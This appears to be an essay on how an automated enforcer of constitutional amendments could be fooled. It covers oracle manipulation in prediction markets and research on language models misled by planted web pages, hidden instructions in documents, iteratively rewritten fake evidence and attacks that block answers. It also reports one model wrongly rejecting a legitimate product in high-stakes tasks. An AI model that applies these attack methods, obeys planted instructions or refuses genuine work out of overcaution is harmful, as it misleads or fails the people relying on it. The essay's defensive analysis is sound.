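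UMA tries to deter dishonest voting by taking tokens from voters on the losing side. Its designers also intend that buying enough tokens to control a vote should cost more than anyone could gain from it. *SoK* (2025), a survey of blockchain prediction markets, points out that the penalty encourages voters to agree with the majority, whether or not the majority is right. Voters can usually expect one another to choose the truth because it is the obvious answer. But if a large token holder visibly backs a false answer early, others may follow to avoid the penalty.

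The survey found that five wallets controlled 45.6 per cent of UMA's votes. The top 13 had over 65 per cent, enough to pass a result. *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?* (2026) adds that a small group can also gain influence when few other holders take part.

A simple calculation shows how a bet can outweigh the penalty. Suppose that a voter will lose *L* by ending up on the losing side, but will collect *B* on a bet if the false outcome wins. The false outcome has probability *q* of winning if the voter supports the truth, and *q + d* if the voter supports the false outcome. Leaving aside voting rewards and changes in the token's price, the voter expects to do better by supporting the false outcome when

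*d × B > L × (1 − 2q − d)*

If the penalty is $1,000 and *q* and *d* are both 10 per cent, any bet that would pay more than $7,000 is enough. If *q* is above 50 per cent, the right-hand side is negative, so the voter does better by supporting the false outcome even without a bet.

For a president who would stay in office, *B* is enormous, and no ordinary fine would outweigh it. If an enforcer let a panel settle disputed amendments, it would have to keep people with such a stake off the panel, or at least prevent any small group of them from deciding the result.

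### Proposers, waiting and corrections

UMA has since made careless proposals less common. In September 2025 it introduced a contract that lets Polymarket restrict proposals in chosen markets to an approved list of users, although anyone can still dispute a proposal. By November the list had 177 addresses. *Managed Proposers Update* (2025) reports that incorrect proposals fell by 59 per cent and disputes by 68 per cent in the first month, but these figures are UMA's own and cover a short period.

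The list is limited to people with a record of accurate proposals. This helps when proposers misread the rules or act too early, but it does little against a tampered source. A careful proposer who looked at the altered map of Myrnohrad could have reported exactly what it showed.

Waiting for the source's final data would have been more useful. According to Polymarket Guide's *Who is the Oracle Really For?*, experienced users already expected proposers to do this, but the market rules did not mention it as of August 2025. Human proposers can learn an unwritten custom from past disputes, but an enforcer would need a written rule that specifies which version of a record counts and what to do if the institution changes it before the decision takes effect.

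An enforcer would need a separate rule for corrections that arrive later. Polymarket did not reverse its Paris payouts, and the map of Myrnohrad was restored only after winners had been paid. ChainSecurity's *Polymarket NegRiskAdapter Audit* describes an emergency procedure in some Polymarket markets that lets authorised accounts impose a result. Giving someone a similar power over an enforcer could let them cancel a false amendment, but also a real one.

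Longer checks can also cause failures. In July 2026, the security company OpenZeppelin examined new UMA contracts for Polymarket. Its *UMA OOReporter Audit* (2026) describes a flaw that would have prevented some existing markets from reaching a result through UMA if administrators had raised the minimum challenge period, because those markets' permitted periods would have been too short. UMA fixed the flaw. A similar mistake in an enforcer could block an amendment already under way when somebody tightened the checks.

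The audit also notes that the contracts don't limit how long a question can stay open, and it assumes that everyone with special permissions is honest. Both would be serious gaps in a system meant to restrain a president, because an endless delay would keep the old rule in force and the president might appoint the people with special permissions.

The bets also gave people a reason to falsify the sources. Météo-France runs its station for pilots and air traffic controllers, and the institute draws its map for readers who follow the war. Neither organisation had chosen to take on the risk created when strangers attached large payouts to its data. An automated enforcer would create the same risk for a clerk's roll call. A record that had mostly interested historians and journalists would decide who commanded the country's robots, so it would need better protection before the enforcer started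 to rely on it.

### Bets and constitutional acts

A betting site can define its own question. If its rules settle a bet by whether a particular map shows a town under Russian control, the settlement can be correct under those rules even if the map is false. But an enforcer usually has to establish that the assembly voted, regardless of what the gazette printed. The distinction is less clear where publication is part of the legal act, as with the rulings of Poland's Constitutional Tribunal.

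Bettors also want their money quickly, and a site with thousands of small questions can't spend a week investigating each one. Constitutional amendments are rare and important enough to justify a slower procedure, though the last day of a president's term would still be a hard deadline.

The known cases can't show how often such attacks succeed, because they came to light only when someone noticed something odd. They also involved institutions that wanted to correct the record. Météo-France went to the police, and the institute apologised. A government that had invented a vote would do neither, and it would have far more money and staff than someone trying to win a few thousand dollars on a weather bet.

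A parliamentary vote is better witnessed than a thermometer reading, because a thermometer may be unattended when somebody tampers with it. Members who opposed an invented amendment would also have at least as much reason to object as a bettor who lost money on a tampered reading.

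## How language models judge fabricated evidence

Members who object to an invented amendment can help only if the enforcer accepts their statements over the gazette. It would have to compare those statements with the roll call, the notice and the news reports, and decide which to accept. A large language model is the obvious tool for this, because it can read documents in almost any format and give reasons for its conclusion.

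Researchers and companies have tested language models on the kind of question that betting markets settle, measuring how often the models are right when nobody is trying to deceive them. Other researchers have planted false evidence and measured how the models respond.

### Accuracy without an attacker

In *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution*, Tarun Kota of Yale University tested three models on 1,189 questions that Kalshi, an American betting exchange, had already settled. Kota chose questions that closed in May 2025 or later so that the models could not have learned the answers in training. For each question, the models received the same packet of up to ten web sources and had to answer yes or no, with a confidence score. The models were DeepSeek-V3, Llama-3.3-70B and an OpenAI model that is named as GPT-5 Nano in the paper's text and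 GPT-4o in its tables.

Each model answered 81 to 82 per cent of the questions correctly. When the models voted independently, with votes weighted by confidence, accuracy rose to 83.43 per cent. A program that always answered "no" would have scored 59 per cent. The voting system was right on 92.9 per cent of sports questions and 91.3 per cent of election questions, but on 79.4 per cent of politics questions, the category that includes most official acts.

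The companies that run oracles report similar figures. Chainlink's *Empirical Evidence in AI Oracle Development* gives an accuracy of 89.3 per cent for a system built on GPT-4o and tested on 1,660 settled Polymarket bets. Accuracy was 99.7 per cent on sports and 84.3 per cent on politics. Chainlink used only markets with more than $100,000 in trades, which probably concern events with more news coverage than most. Kota adds that Chainlink did not exclude events that might have appeared in GPT-4o's training data.

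UMA, whose oracle settles most Polymarket questions, has an experimental bot that proposes answers. UMA's *AI Is Helping Us Find the Truth. Here’s How* (2025) reports that the bot was about 78 per cent accurate overall, and about 95 per cent accurate excluding cases in which it answered too early or the question was ambiguous. The bot ran alongside the real oracle and could not settle questions. One of its components can reject an answer for lack of evidence and make the system try again later. The gap between the two figures suggests that waiting when evidence is lacking matters a great deal, if the deadline allows it.

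Chainlink's system also had trouble with the order of events, such as whether a central bank announced a rate rise before or after an economic report came out. An enforcer would face this problem whenever the order of events determined whether a vote was lawful. If the constitution required two weeks' notice of an amendment, the model would have to work out when the notice went out and when the session began, perhaps from articles that gave only "yesterday" or "last month" as the date.

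### Models that make the same mistakes

In Kota's test, a simple majority of several models was right 82.93 per cent of the time, barely better than one model alone. A majority can correct one model's mistake, so if three models that are each right about 82 per cent of the time made unrelated mistakes, their majority would be right about 91 per cent of the time.

The models tended to fail on the same questions. The correlation between any two models' errors ranged from 0.529 to 0.689, where 0 means unrelated errors and 1 means identical ones. Llama was wrong in 77 per cent of the cases that DeepSeek got wrong. One reason is that all three read the same packet, so if the packet lacked the crucial fact, none could supply it. Another, according to Chainlink, is that models increasingly share training data and may share biases as a result.

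Agreement was still informative, particularly when the models were also confident. Kota divided the questions at the median confidence score.

| Models' answers | Questions | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| All agreed, higher confidence | 563 | 97.87% |
| All agreed, lower confidence | 415 | 75.42% |
| Split, higher confidence | 46 | 56.52% |
| Split, lower confidence | 165 | 58.18% |

Kota suggests letting the models settle the questions in the top row, about 47 per cent of the total, and sending the rest to people. The models got 12 of those 563 questions wrong. That error rate might be tolerable for small bets, but not for the invented assembly, where only 1 claim in 100 is genuine. Suppose the rate were the same for true and false claims. Given 10,000 claims, the models would then accept about 98 genuine ones and 211 false ones.

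The figure also comes from a test in which nobody planted evidence. An attacker who got one false notice into the packet that all three models read might produce the confident agreement that Kota's rule treats as safe.

In a second set-up, each model was given the others' reasoning and could change its answer before a final vote. This seemed to reduce accuracy, which fell to about 76 per cent. Kota attributes the fall to models abandoning correct answers in response to confident but wrong reasoning from other models.

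The paper's numbers don't support the idea that debate lowered accuracy. The fall amounts to roughly 87 questions, but the models changed only 88 of their 3,567 answers during the debates, 45 from right to wrong and 43 from wrong to right. The difference was already there before the debate. When all three models agreed at the outset, they were right 80.24 per cent of the time, against 88.34 per cent in the test without debate, although the two set-ups were supposed to be identical up to that point. Something else must have differed between the two runs. The result is therefore weak evidence that debate does harm, but there is no sign that it helped either. When the models disagreed at first but reached agreement through debate, they were right only 56.9 per cent of the time.

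### Invented web pages

Chen, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?*, tested how 13 models with web search respond to planted evidence. They used 44 questions about health, finance, law and consumer technology. In each attack, they intercepted the model's searches and replaced up to three of the ten results with fabricated pages promoting a particular product or service. They ran every question with six versions of the attack and once without an attack, for a total of 308 cases per model. An attack succeeded if the model's final answer recommended the promoted product or service.

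Three versions worked by making the pages look trustworthy:

- In a forged authority attack, one page posed as the site of an institution.
- In a false consensus attack, three pages of apparently different kinds, such as an institution, a news site and a forum, each supported the claim without mentioning the others.
- In a citation chain, a review cited a forged authority, and a forum post cited both.

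The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded. The column for all attacks includes three other versions, which used hidden text or misleading search summaries and rarely worked.

| Model | All attacks | Forged authority | False consensus | Citation chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.8% | 0.0% | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 9.1% | 11.4% | 9.1% | 31.8% |
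| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 21.2% | 18.2% | 52.3% | 50.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 31.4% | 27.3% | 72.7% | 65.9% |
| Average of all 13 | 13.4% | 14.2% | 24.8% | 37.2% |

The choice of model affected the results more than anything else the researchers varied. Price may be a factor, and Chen and colleagues worry that people who use cheaper models get weaker protection without knowing it.

The forged-authority attack used one search result and the other two attacks used three each, so the averages don't separate the effect of variety from that of quantity. A follow-up test on Gemini 3 Flash measured the two separately. The false-consensus attack succeeded 39 per cent of the time with one page, 55 per cent with two different pages and 77 per cent with three. Repeating the same institutional page up to three times made almost no difference, and neither did the position of the fakes in the list. The test covered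 only this model, the most easily fooled of the 13.

If the finding holds for other models, an attacker would gain little by posting the false gazette notice in ten places. Following the notice with a news report about it and a lawyer's commentary on both would be more effective. The report and commentary would depend on the notice, but all three would look like separate sources. An honest broadcaster and an honest lawyer might even write the report and commentary.

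In 15 per cent of the failed citation chains, the answer still moved noticeably towards the attacker's aim without recommending it. Models also tended to overrate their own answers after a successful attack. On questions about consumer technology, the researchers asked each model to rate the credibility of its answer from 0 to 1, and had a separate model rate the same answer. After successful attacks, the models rated their own answers 0.61 on average, while the separate model rated them 0.30. An enforcer should therefore not rely on a model to review its own verdict.

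Resistant models seemed to resist for different reasons. Claude Sonnet 4.6 often pointed out that some results looked coordinated and then answered from the rest. GPT-5.4-mini searched very little, which the researchers take as a sign that it relied on what it had learned in training. That works for established medical advice, but not for an enforcer checking last week's vote, which took place after its training.

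These rates don't apply directly to official acts. Recommending a product is a matter of judgement, whereas a vote leaves a record that the model can look for. The researchers also made sure that every search returned at least one fake, which a real attacker couldn't guarantee. But they assumed that the attacker did not control government sites, universities or Wikipedia. The intruders who published false notices through Poland's press agency and Brazil's warrant registry had that kind of control, and a president who ran the gazette would have it without needing to break in.

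### Instructions hidden in documents

A document can also contain instructions for the model that reads it, hidden from human readers. For example, a gazette notice that looks ordinary on screen might contain a hidden instruction to treat the amendment it announces as valid.

In the test by Chen and colleagues, hidden orders succeeded in only 0.3 per cent of cases on average and hidden false statements in 2.4 per cent, but with Gemini 3 Flash the figures were 2.3 and 18.2 per cent. Chen and colleagues think that developers have trained models to recognise and refuse suspicious orders, but that this training does little against false statements presented as evidence. Giving the model only the text that a person would see on the page should remove most of this risk, and would be a sensible precaution whatever the measured rate.

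### Evidence revised until it convinces

An attacker with time to prepare can try a fake on one model and rewrite it before showing it to another. Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Facade of Truth*, automated this process. They had GPT-4.1 turn genuine news articles into 4,800 false claims and invent evidence for each one. In two further roles, the same model flagged anything that clashed with well-known facts and rewrote the evidence to remove the clash. The researchers then asked several models to rate each claim from 1 (strongly disbelieve) to 5 (strongly believe).

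The table shows the average scores for the hardest claims, which stayed close to the original article and changed its conclusion.

| Model | No evidence | First draft | After three rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.94 | 1.72 | 3.91 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 2.39 | 2.27 | 4.07 |
| Llama3-8B | 2.00 | 1.79 | 3.39 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 2.56 | 2.68 | 3.85 |
| Qwen-turbo, reasoning on | 2.03 | 2.15 | 4.05 |
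| Qwen-turbo, reasoning off | 2.09 | 2.23 | 3.36 |

Belief rose by an average of 93 per cent across all models and difficulty levels. That percentage is hard to interpret because the scale starts at 1, but on the hardest claims every model's score moved from doubt to at least mild belief. A single piece of rewritten evidence produced most of the effect.

More capable models were not clearly safer. GPT-5 ended up accepting the false claims almost as strongly as GPT-3.5-turbo, a much older model. Qwen-turbo accepted them more strongly when it reasoned step by step than when it answered directly. The researchers suspect that reasoning models give too much weight to whether the material they are given is consistent. That would be a serious weakness in an enforcer facing a government that could make all its false records agree.

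In a test with 800 questions from people seeking guidance, GPT-5 also changed 29 per cent of its suggestions when given the false evidence, often from cautious to riskier advice.

The clumsy first drafts of the evidence, however, slightly lowered GPT-5's belief in the claims compared with no evidence. This is consistent with the risk that a clumsy forgery could discredit a genuine amendment, but it is weak support because the claims were false and the drop was small.

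It is unclear how much of the rise in belief was a failure. A sensible reader should believe a claim more after seeing good evidence for it, and human experts judged 89.5 per cent of the fabricated pieces credible. The main experiments used only false claims, so they can't separate gullibility from a normal response to evidence. The models also had to judge the evidence without being able to look for its source. An enforcer that received a persuasive report of a vote could check the roll call, so the danger in this experiment applies mainly to an enforcer that doesn't check.

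### Attacks that block an answer

In *The Web Doesn't Sit Still*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) built an attack that improves with feedback. One model writes a forged document and inserts it into the search results of a second, defending model. A third model examines the defender's reasoning and judges whether the attack worked. Over three rounds, the attacker compares its successes with its failures and revises its strategies, while the defender gets a written description of the strategies discovered so far.

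The researchers tested five models on questions that require several facts, such as where the director of a certain film was born. They distinguished two kinds of successful attack, those in which the model adopted the false evidence and those in which it noticed that the sources contradicted one another and declined to answer. The table shows results for 100 questions from one of the three sets, after the last round and with the defender's description fully up to date. An answer counted as correct only if the fake had not affected the reasoning.

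| Model | Correct without attack | Correct under attack | False evidence adopted | Answer blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Turbo | 90 | 42 | 32 | 22 |
| Qwen3-Max | 92 | 25 | 15 | 60 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 88 | 13 | 11 | 75 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 93 | 38 | 3 | 45 |
| GLM-5.1 | 92 | 82 | 2 | 12 |

With four of the five models, the attack spoiled more than half of the answers that had been correct, mostly by blocking them. An older attack, AuthChain, blocked far fewer answers but got all five models to adopt false evidence more often on these questions, even with an up-to-date defence.

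An automated enforcer keeps applying the old rule while it is undecided, so its failure to answer can do serious harm, whereas in most uses of a search tool it would only be a nuisance compared with a wrong answer. Suppose the assembly has just stripped the presidency of its emergency powers. The president would only need to supply a forged roll call that contradicted the genuine one, without persuading the enforcer that the vote failed. DeepSeek-V3.2's results suggest that some models would then give up.

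The attacker's own strategies became more specific over time. Early ones were vague plans to present contradictory stories. A later one used a web of separate documents that all supported the same false fact, which is close to the false consensus that worked so well on Gemini 3 Flash. Another kept the genuine data but altered one inconspicuous detail, and it succeeded even though the defending model had recognised the pattern. In the invented assembly, such a detail could be one member's vote.

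The experiment shows that a good score against earlier fakes is a poor guide to performance against later ones. It used trivia questions with known answers and a fixed collection of documents into which the researchers could insert a forged page at will, so it does not show how often the same attacks would work on a national gazette.

### True events that models reject

Most of these tests count only successful attacks, so a model that refuses everything suspicious would score perfectly. Chen and colleagues looked for the opposite error in a smaller experiment about OpenClaw, a real program that lets an AI model carry out tasks on a person's computer. People extend it by installing add-ons called skills. The researchers asked two models to recommend a skill for each of ten tasks with serious consequences, such as booking travel or running a payroll.

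With genuine search results, Claude Sonnet 4.6 denied in eight of ten cases that OpenClaw or its skills were a legitimate option, and never gave a useful answer. GPT-5.4-mini answered sensibly every time. When the researchers added three pages promoting an invented skill, Claude rejected the skill in all ten cases, while GPT-5.4-mini recommended it in all ten and supplied the command to install it.

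These two models had the best scores in the main test. GPT-5.4-mini had fallen for less than 1 per cent of the attacks there, so a low failure rate on one kind of question did not guarantee a low rate on another. Claude was cautious partly because of the stakes. When the researchers changed four tasks so that the program would only read information, Claude no longer denied that the product was legitimate, though it still seldom gave a useful answer. The samples are tiny, and Claude did not wrongly reject another agent program or a set of ordinary developer tools. But an enforcer would handle the highest-stakes decisions, and a model that becomes more suspicious as the stakes rise might block lawful amendments along with false ones.

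Models may also wrongly reject genuine evidence of events that happened after their training data ends, because those events can look implausible to them. In one of Kota's questions, which involves an official act, the models had to decide whether the first budget reconciliation bill to become law before 2027 would cut Medicaid, the American health programme for people on low incomes, by at least $800 billion. The correct answer was yes. The sources put the cuts at about $625 billion in one chamber's bill and over $200 billion more in the other's. All three models did the sum correctly but answered no because no source confirmed that a bill had become law.

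The models' caution was reasonable, but their answer was wrong. They had no proof of enactment, so they should have reported uncertainty. The test allowed only yes or no, although a low confidence score could have expressed some doubt. The models made a similar mistake when asked whether the American stock market had reached a certain level. Every source was an old forecast, and the models treated the lack of later reports as a sign that it had not. In both cases, they treated missing evidence as evidence that the event had not happened. Neither case shows how a model behaves when good evidence of an event conflicts with its expectations, which an enforcer would need to know.

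The problem could grow with time, because Forethought's design relies on reloading the original copy of the enforcer. After twenty years, that copy would have no information about anyone in the government, and the parties and perhaps the gazette's format would have changed too. Although the original copy might interpret the constitution most faithfully, it might also be the least able to recognise a genuine amendment.

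### What the defences cost

The simplest defence is to tell the model to be careful. Chen and colleagues instructed models to examine and compare sources and watch for signs of manipulation. Attack success rates fell from 31.4 to 24.6 per cent for Gemini 3 Flash, from 20.1 to 12.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and from 17.4 to 6.1 per cent for MiniMax-M2.7. The instructions require almost no extra computation, but Chen and colleagues did not report whether they made the models reject genuine material more often.

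The software around the model can matter as much as its instructions. When the researchers ran the same three models inside OpenClaw with its usual settings, two became harder to fool. The third, Gemini 3 Flash, became slightly easier to fool overall, and its failure rate against a forged authority rose by 31.8 percentage points. The researchers did not identify which part of OpenClaw caused these changes. An enforcer's developers would therefore have to test the complete system and retest it after every change.

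A description of the attacker's current methods was the best defence that Wang and colleagues measured. In the first round on the questions in the table above, it cut the share of GLM-5.1's answers that the attack spoiled from 69 to 16 per cent. With DeepSeek-V3.2 the share stayed at 89 per cent, because the model adopted false evidence less often (7 cases instead of 24) but failed to answer more often (82 instead of 65). The defence also requires detailed knowledge of the attacker's methods, which a real enforcer would rarely have before the first attack.

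Filters that looked for suspicious keywords or unnatural wording had almost no effect, because the forged documents read like ordinary prose. RobustRAG, which has the model answer from each source separately and then combines the answers, did moderately well. It should help when one source among many is false, but it would do little against a government whose false sources all agreed.

Wan and colleagues proposed having another model read the evidence first and attach a note on its apparent purpose, such as misleading framing. When GPT-4.1 wrote the notes, GPT-5's belief in the hardest claims fell from 3.91 to 2.81, but the test was favourable because GPT-4.1 had also written the fakes. With notes from Qwen2.5-72B, the score fell only to 3.51.

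The evidence that a model can detect the purpose of fabricated evidence is also weaker than it looks. GPT-5 recognised about 99 per cent of the fabricated pieces as supporting the claim, but genuine evidence can support a claim too. A real roll call with 100 votes in favour strongly supports the claim that the amendment passed. Until someone tries the method on true claims, no one can tell how many genuine records it would discredit.

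Chen and colleagues conclude that instructions can't replace checks on where each source comes from and whether apparently separate sources share an origin, though they did not build or test such checks. Caldarelli (2025) argues more broadly in *Can Artificial Intelligence solve the blockchain oracle problem?* that AI can filter data and detect anomalies but still depends on inputs it cannot verify. An enforcer that uses anomaly detection might also flag a lawful vote to change the constitution, because such votes are rare.

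People could review the doubtful cases, as Kota and UMA both recommend. Kota's strictest rule would have sent them 53 per cent of the questions. Reviewing that share would be expensive for a betting site but affordable for constitutional amendments, which are rare. Finding reviewers whom the president could neither appoint nor threaten would be harder, and a flood of forged claims just before a deadline could overwhelm them.

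## Corroboration across independent sources

An enforcer that can't trust one report of a vote can look for others. Suppose the clerk, the broadcaster and a newspaper all report that the assembly abolished the term limit. If each had its own staff in the chamber, a forger would have had to deceive or corrupt all three, but if they all relied on the gazette, the forger would only have had to falsify that.

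### The arithmetic of agreement

Bayes' rule shows how much a report should change the probability of an event. Let *V* mean that the amendment passed, *N* that it did not, and *R* that a source reports that it passed. *P(V | R)* is the probability of *V* given *R*. The rule gives

*P(V | R) = P(R | V) × P(V) / P(R)*

*P(N | R) = P(R | N) × P(N) / P(R)*

Dividing one line by the other removes *P(R)* and leaves an equation in odds:

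*odds after the report = odds before × P(R | V) / P(R | N)*

The last fraction, the likelihood ratio, compares how often the source would make this report if the amendment had passed with how often it would if the amendment hadn't. When reports are independent, their probabilities multiply, so their likelihood ratios multiply too.

In the invented assembly, only 1 per cent of claims are genuine, so the odds are 1 to 99. Suppose each source reports a real vote with probability 0.95 and a false one with probability 0.05, which gives a likelihood ratio of 19. One report raises the probability that the claim is genuine to 16 per cent, and a second raises it to 78 per cent. A third brings the odds to 19³ to 99, or about 69 to 1, which is a probability of 98.6 per cent.

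Bovens and Hartmann, in *Coherence, Belief Expansion and Bayesian Networks*, reach the same formula for any number of equally reliable witnesses. They define witnesses as independent if, once you know whether the event happened, learning one witness's report doesn't help you predict another's. Honest witnesses can therefore agree all the time and still be independent, because the event itself explains their agreement.

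The calculation also depends on how reliable the sources are. When a reader knows only that they do better than chance, Bovens and Hartmann propose averaging the result over all possible levels of reliability. By that method, three agreeing sources would raise the 1 per cent probability in the invented assembly to only about 26 per cent.

They also discuss coherence, or how well different reports fit together. In their example, the police divide Tokyo into 100 squares and ask two witnesses where a body is. The witnesses might name squares 41 to 60 and 51 to 70, or squares 50 to 60 and 51 to 61. Both pairs overlap by ten squares, but the second pair fits together better and deserves more confidence. With the error rates above, the probability that both witnesses are right is about 89 per cent for the first pair and 97 per cent for the second.

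This result depends on the witnesses being independent. A government that wrote the roll call, the gazette notice and the broadcaster's script could make all three fully consistent, and language models have already accepted fakes that agreed with one another.

### When one attacker controls every source

Now suppose that, if no vote took place, there is a 2 per cent chance that one attacker controls all three sources and makes them all report one. This is a shared compromise. The three false reports can then arise in two ways, through the attack or through three separate errors:

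*0.02 + 0.98 × 0.05³ ≈ 0.0201*

The probability that all three sources report a real vote is still 0.95³, or about 0.857. The attack therefore reduces the likelihood ratio from 6,859 to about 43, and the probability that the amendment passed falls from 98.6 to about 30 per cent.

However many sources of the same kind agree, the probability can't exceed about 34 per cent, because the likelihood ratio can't exceed 50. The ratio's numerator is a probability, so it is at most 1, and its denominator is at least 0.02, which gives a maximum of 1/0.02 = 50.

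| Agreeing sources | Probability if all are independent | Probability with a 2% chance of shared attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16.1% | 12.2% |
| 2 | 78.5% | 28.9% |
| 3 | 98.6% | 30.1% |
| 5 | Over 99.99% | 28.1% |
| 10 | Over 99.99% | 23.2% |
| 20 | Over 99.99% | 15.3% |

The last column peaks at three sources and then falls. If each source misses 5 per cent of real votes, all 20 will report a real vote 36 per cent of the time. An attacker who controls all 20 can make them report a fake one every time, so perfect agreement starts to count as evidence of an attack.

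Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016), in *Too good to be true*, found the same pattern in a model of police line-ups. In the experiments they used, witnesses picked out the real culprit 52 per cent of the time, and they estimated that witnesses would pick an innocent suspect 13 per cent of the time. They also assumed that a badly run line-up would lead 90 per cent of witnesses to pick the suspect, guilty or not. If 1 line-up in 100 was badly run, and guilt was as likely as innocence beforehand, no number of unanimous witnesses could make guilt 95 per cent certain. Even if only 1 in 10,000 was badly run, ten unanimous witnesses were weaker evidence of guilt than three.

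The researchers connect this with a rule of the Sanhedrin, the high court of ancient Jewish law, which acquitted a defendant if all its judges voted to convict. An enforcer shouldn't copy the rule, because an attacker who knew about it could add one dissenting report to avoid unanimity. The enforcer could instead look for a source that the same attacker couldn't have reached. If such a source provided a fourth report, with the usual likelihood ratio of 19, the probability would rise from 30 to 89 per cent. A fifth such report would raise it to over 99 per cent.

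The 2 per cent chance of a shared attack is only an illustration, because nobody has measured it. To be 99 per cent sure of the vote from exposed sources alone, the enforcer would need that chance to be below about 1 in 10,000, and it is hard to see how anyone could establish that for three offices in the same capital. If the president appointed the heads of all three, 50 per cent might be a fairer estimate, and their reports could then raise the probability of the vote from 1 per cent to no more than 2 per cent.

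### Looking for a common origin

The enforcer therefore has to find out which sources could fail together, preferably before any dispute begins.

| Shared link | What to check | How it could mislead the enforcer |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | Company registers, funding and who appoints the editors | The president's allies own the broadcaster and two newspapers |
| Supplier | Contracts for hosting, publishing software and equipment | One contractor can alter both the roll call and the gazette |
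| Login | The accounts and administrators able to change each record | One stolen password opens several registers |
| Wire copy | Identical sentences, bylines and publication times | Forty newspapers print the same agency dispatch |
| Citation | The source behind each report, and the source behind that | A lawyer's commentary and a news story both rely on one gazette notice |

Tracing citations would have grouped the French assessment of the Niger letters with the letters themselves. News organisations can also repeat one another without saying so. *Sailing the Information Ocean with Awareness of Currents*, by Berti-Equille, Das Sarma and colleagues, mentions false reports of Steve Jobs's death and of a second bankruptcy at United Airlines as recent examples of rumours that spread across many sources.

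Courts try to prevent this kind of dependence. The U.S. Federal Rules of Evidence require a judge to send witnesses out of the courtroom if a party asks, so that they can't hear one another testify. Some people, including the parties, may stay. The judge may also forbid the excluded witnesses to read the testimony. An enforcer would struggle to keep members of an assembly away from the news, but it could ask each of them at once for unpublished details, such as the order of the last few speakers.

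### Copied mistakes

Sources can depend on each other without any contract or byline showing it. Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava, in *Integrating Conflicting Data* (2009), developed a way to detect such dependence from the data alone. In their opening example, five databases list the employers of five computer scientists. One database is right about all five. Another is wrong about three, and two more have copied it, so a majority vote gives the wrong employer for those three.

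The method looks for shared mistakes. Two careful databases will often contain the same true entries, because there is only one truth to find, but they will rarely make the same mistake by chance. Let *ε* be the chance that an independent entry is wrong, *n* the number of possible wrong values, and *c* the share of entries that a copier copies. Each entry that the two databases have in common changes the odds that one copied from the other, or that both copied from somewhere else:

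- the same true value multiplies the odds by *(1 − ε + cε) / (1 − ε)*
- the same false value multiplies them by *(cn + ε − cε) / ε*
- different values multiply them by *1 − c*.

With the settings Dong and colleagues used for real data (*ε* = 0.2, *n* = 100 and *c* = 0.8), a shared true value multiplies the odds that two sources are dependent by only 1.2, but a shared false value multiplies them by about 400. The starting chance of dependence was 20 per cent, or odds of 1 to 4, so a single shared false value raises the odds to about 100 to 1.

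The method could work on a roll call, although each entry can be wrong in only a few ways. Suppose independent tallies get 1 per cent of entries wrong and each entry has three possible wrong values. If two tallies contain the same mistake about one member, the odds of copying rise about 240-fold. The match could still have an innocent cause, since two reporters in the gallery might mishear the same member.

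Because the enforcer doesn't know at first which entries are mistakes, the program starts with a guess about the true values. It uses the guess to estimate which sources copied, gives those sources less weight, revises the guess, and repeats.

Dong and colleagues tried this on 877 online bookshops that listed authors for 1,263 books, and checked the results against the covers of 100 of those books. A simple majority vote gave the right authors for 71 per cent. Allowing for copying raised this to 83 per cent, and also allowing for each shop's accuracy raised it to 87 per cent. A version that recognised similar spellings reached 89 per cent. A majority vote among just the ten most copied shops was right for only 58 per cent.

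In simulations where most sources were copiers, a program that gave more weight to sources it judged accurate but ignored copying did worse than a simple majority vote, because copies made one another look accurate. An enforcer that rated its sources by how often they agreed with the others could make the same mistake.

The researchers also measured how many dishonest sources it took to insert a false value when there were 25 other sources, only 5 of them independent. One dishonest source, the leader, invented the value, and the rest, its followers, repeated it. If the followers copied everything from the leader, even 1,000 dishonest sources failed. If the followers filled in half of their other entries at random, 6 dishonest sources were enough, because the followers no longer looked like copies. If the leader was otherwise perfectly accurate and the followers copied 80 per cent of its entries,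 4 were enough to falsify one fact, but falsifying five facts took more than 700.

An attacker targeting the fictional assembly needs only one false fact. If a few news sites reported on parliament accurately for years and then all reported the same fabricated vote, the program would have very little to detect. The method is therefore better at exposing careless copying than long-planned collusion.

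### How many sources can lie

Computer scientists often assume a maximum number of false sources instead of using probabilities. They developed this approach for groups of machines that keep copies of the same data. Any of the machines may have a Byzantine fault, meaning it can behave in any way, including sending false information.

Let *n* be the number of sources and *f* the largest number that may be false. If all of them answer, at least *n − f* of the answers are honest. For honest answers to outnumber false ones, *n − f* must be greater than *f*, so the enforcer needs at least 2*f* + 1 sources. It can then accept any answer that *f* + 1 sources give, because at least one of those sources is honest.

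The enforcer needs more sources if it can't wait for all of them to answer. Up to *f* of the *n* sources may be false and may never answer, so it must be able to decide after hearing from *n − f*. But the silent sources might be honest ones that an attacker has cut off, in which case *f* of the answers it received may be false. That leaves *n − 2f* honest answers, which must outnumber the *f* false ones, so *n* must be at least 3*f* + 1. *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance* (Castro and Liskov, 1999) gives this argument for a system designed to run over the internet.

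| Sources that may be false | Needed if all answer | Needed if the enforcer can't wait for everyone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 2 | 5 | 7 |
| 3 | 7 | 10 |
| 5 | 11 | 16 |

If one of three sources gives false answers and another is offline, the enforcer might receive one "yes" and one "no". With four sources, and still no more than one false and one offline, it would receive at least three answers, at least two of them true.

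With a deadline, the enforcer can use the lower number only if honest sources are certain to answer in time. *Byzantine Agreement with Less Communication* (2021) gives similar limits for machines that have to agree with one another: fewer than half may be faulty if messages arrive within a known time, and fewer than a third if they might take longer. *Dynamically Sharded Ledgers on a Distributed Hash Table* (2024) adds that digital signatures don't raise the one-third limit. Signatures identify who sent a message, but they don't help determine why another message never arrived.

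Castro and Liskov warn that if a system excludes slow machines as faulty, an attacker can delay honest machines until the system drops them, which is usually easier than taking them over. A president could similarly cut the opposition's internet connection so that an enforcer drops it as a source. The enforcer should therefore require the same number of matching reports even when some sources stop reporting.

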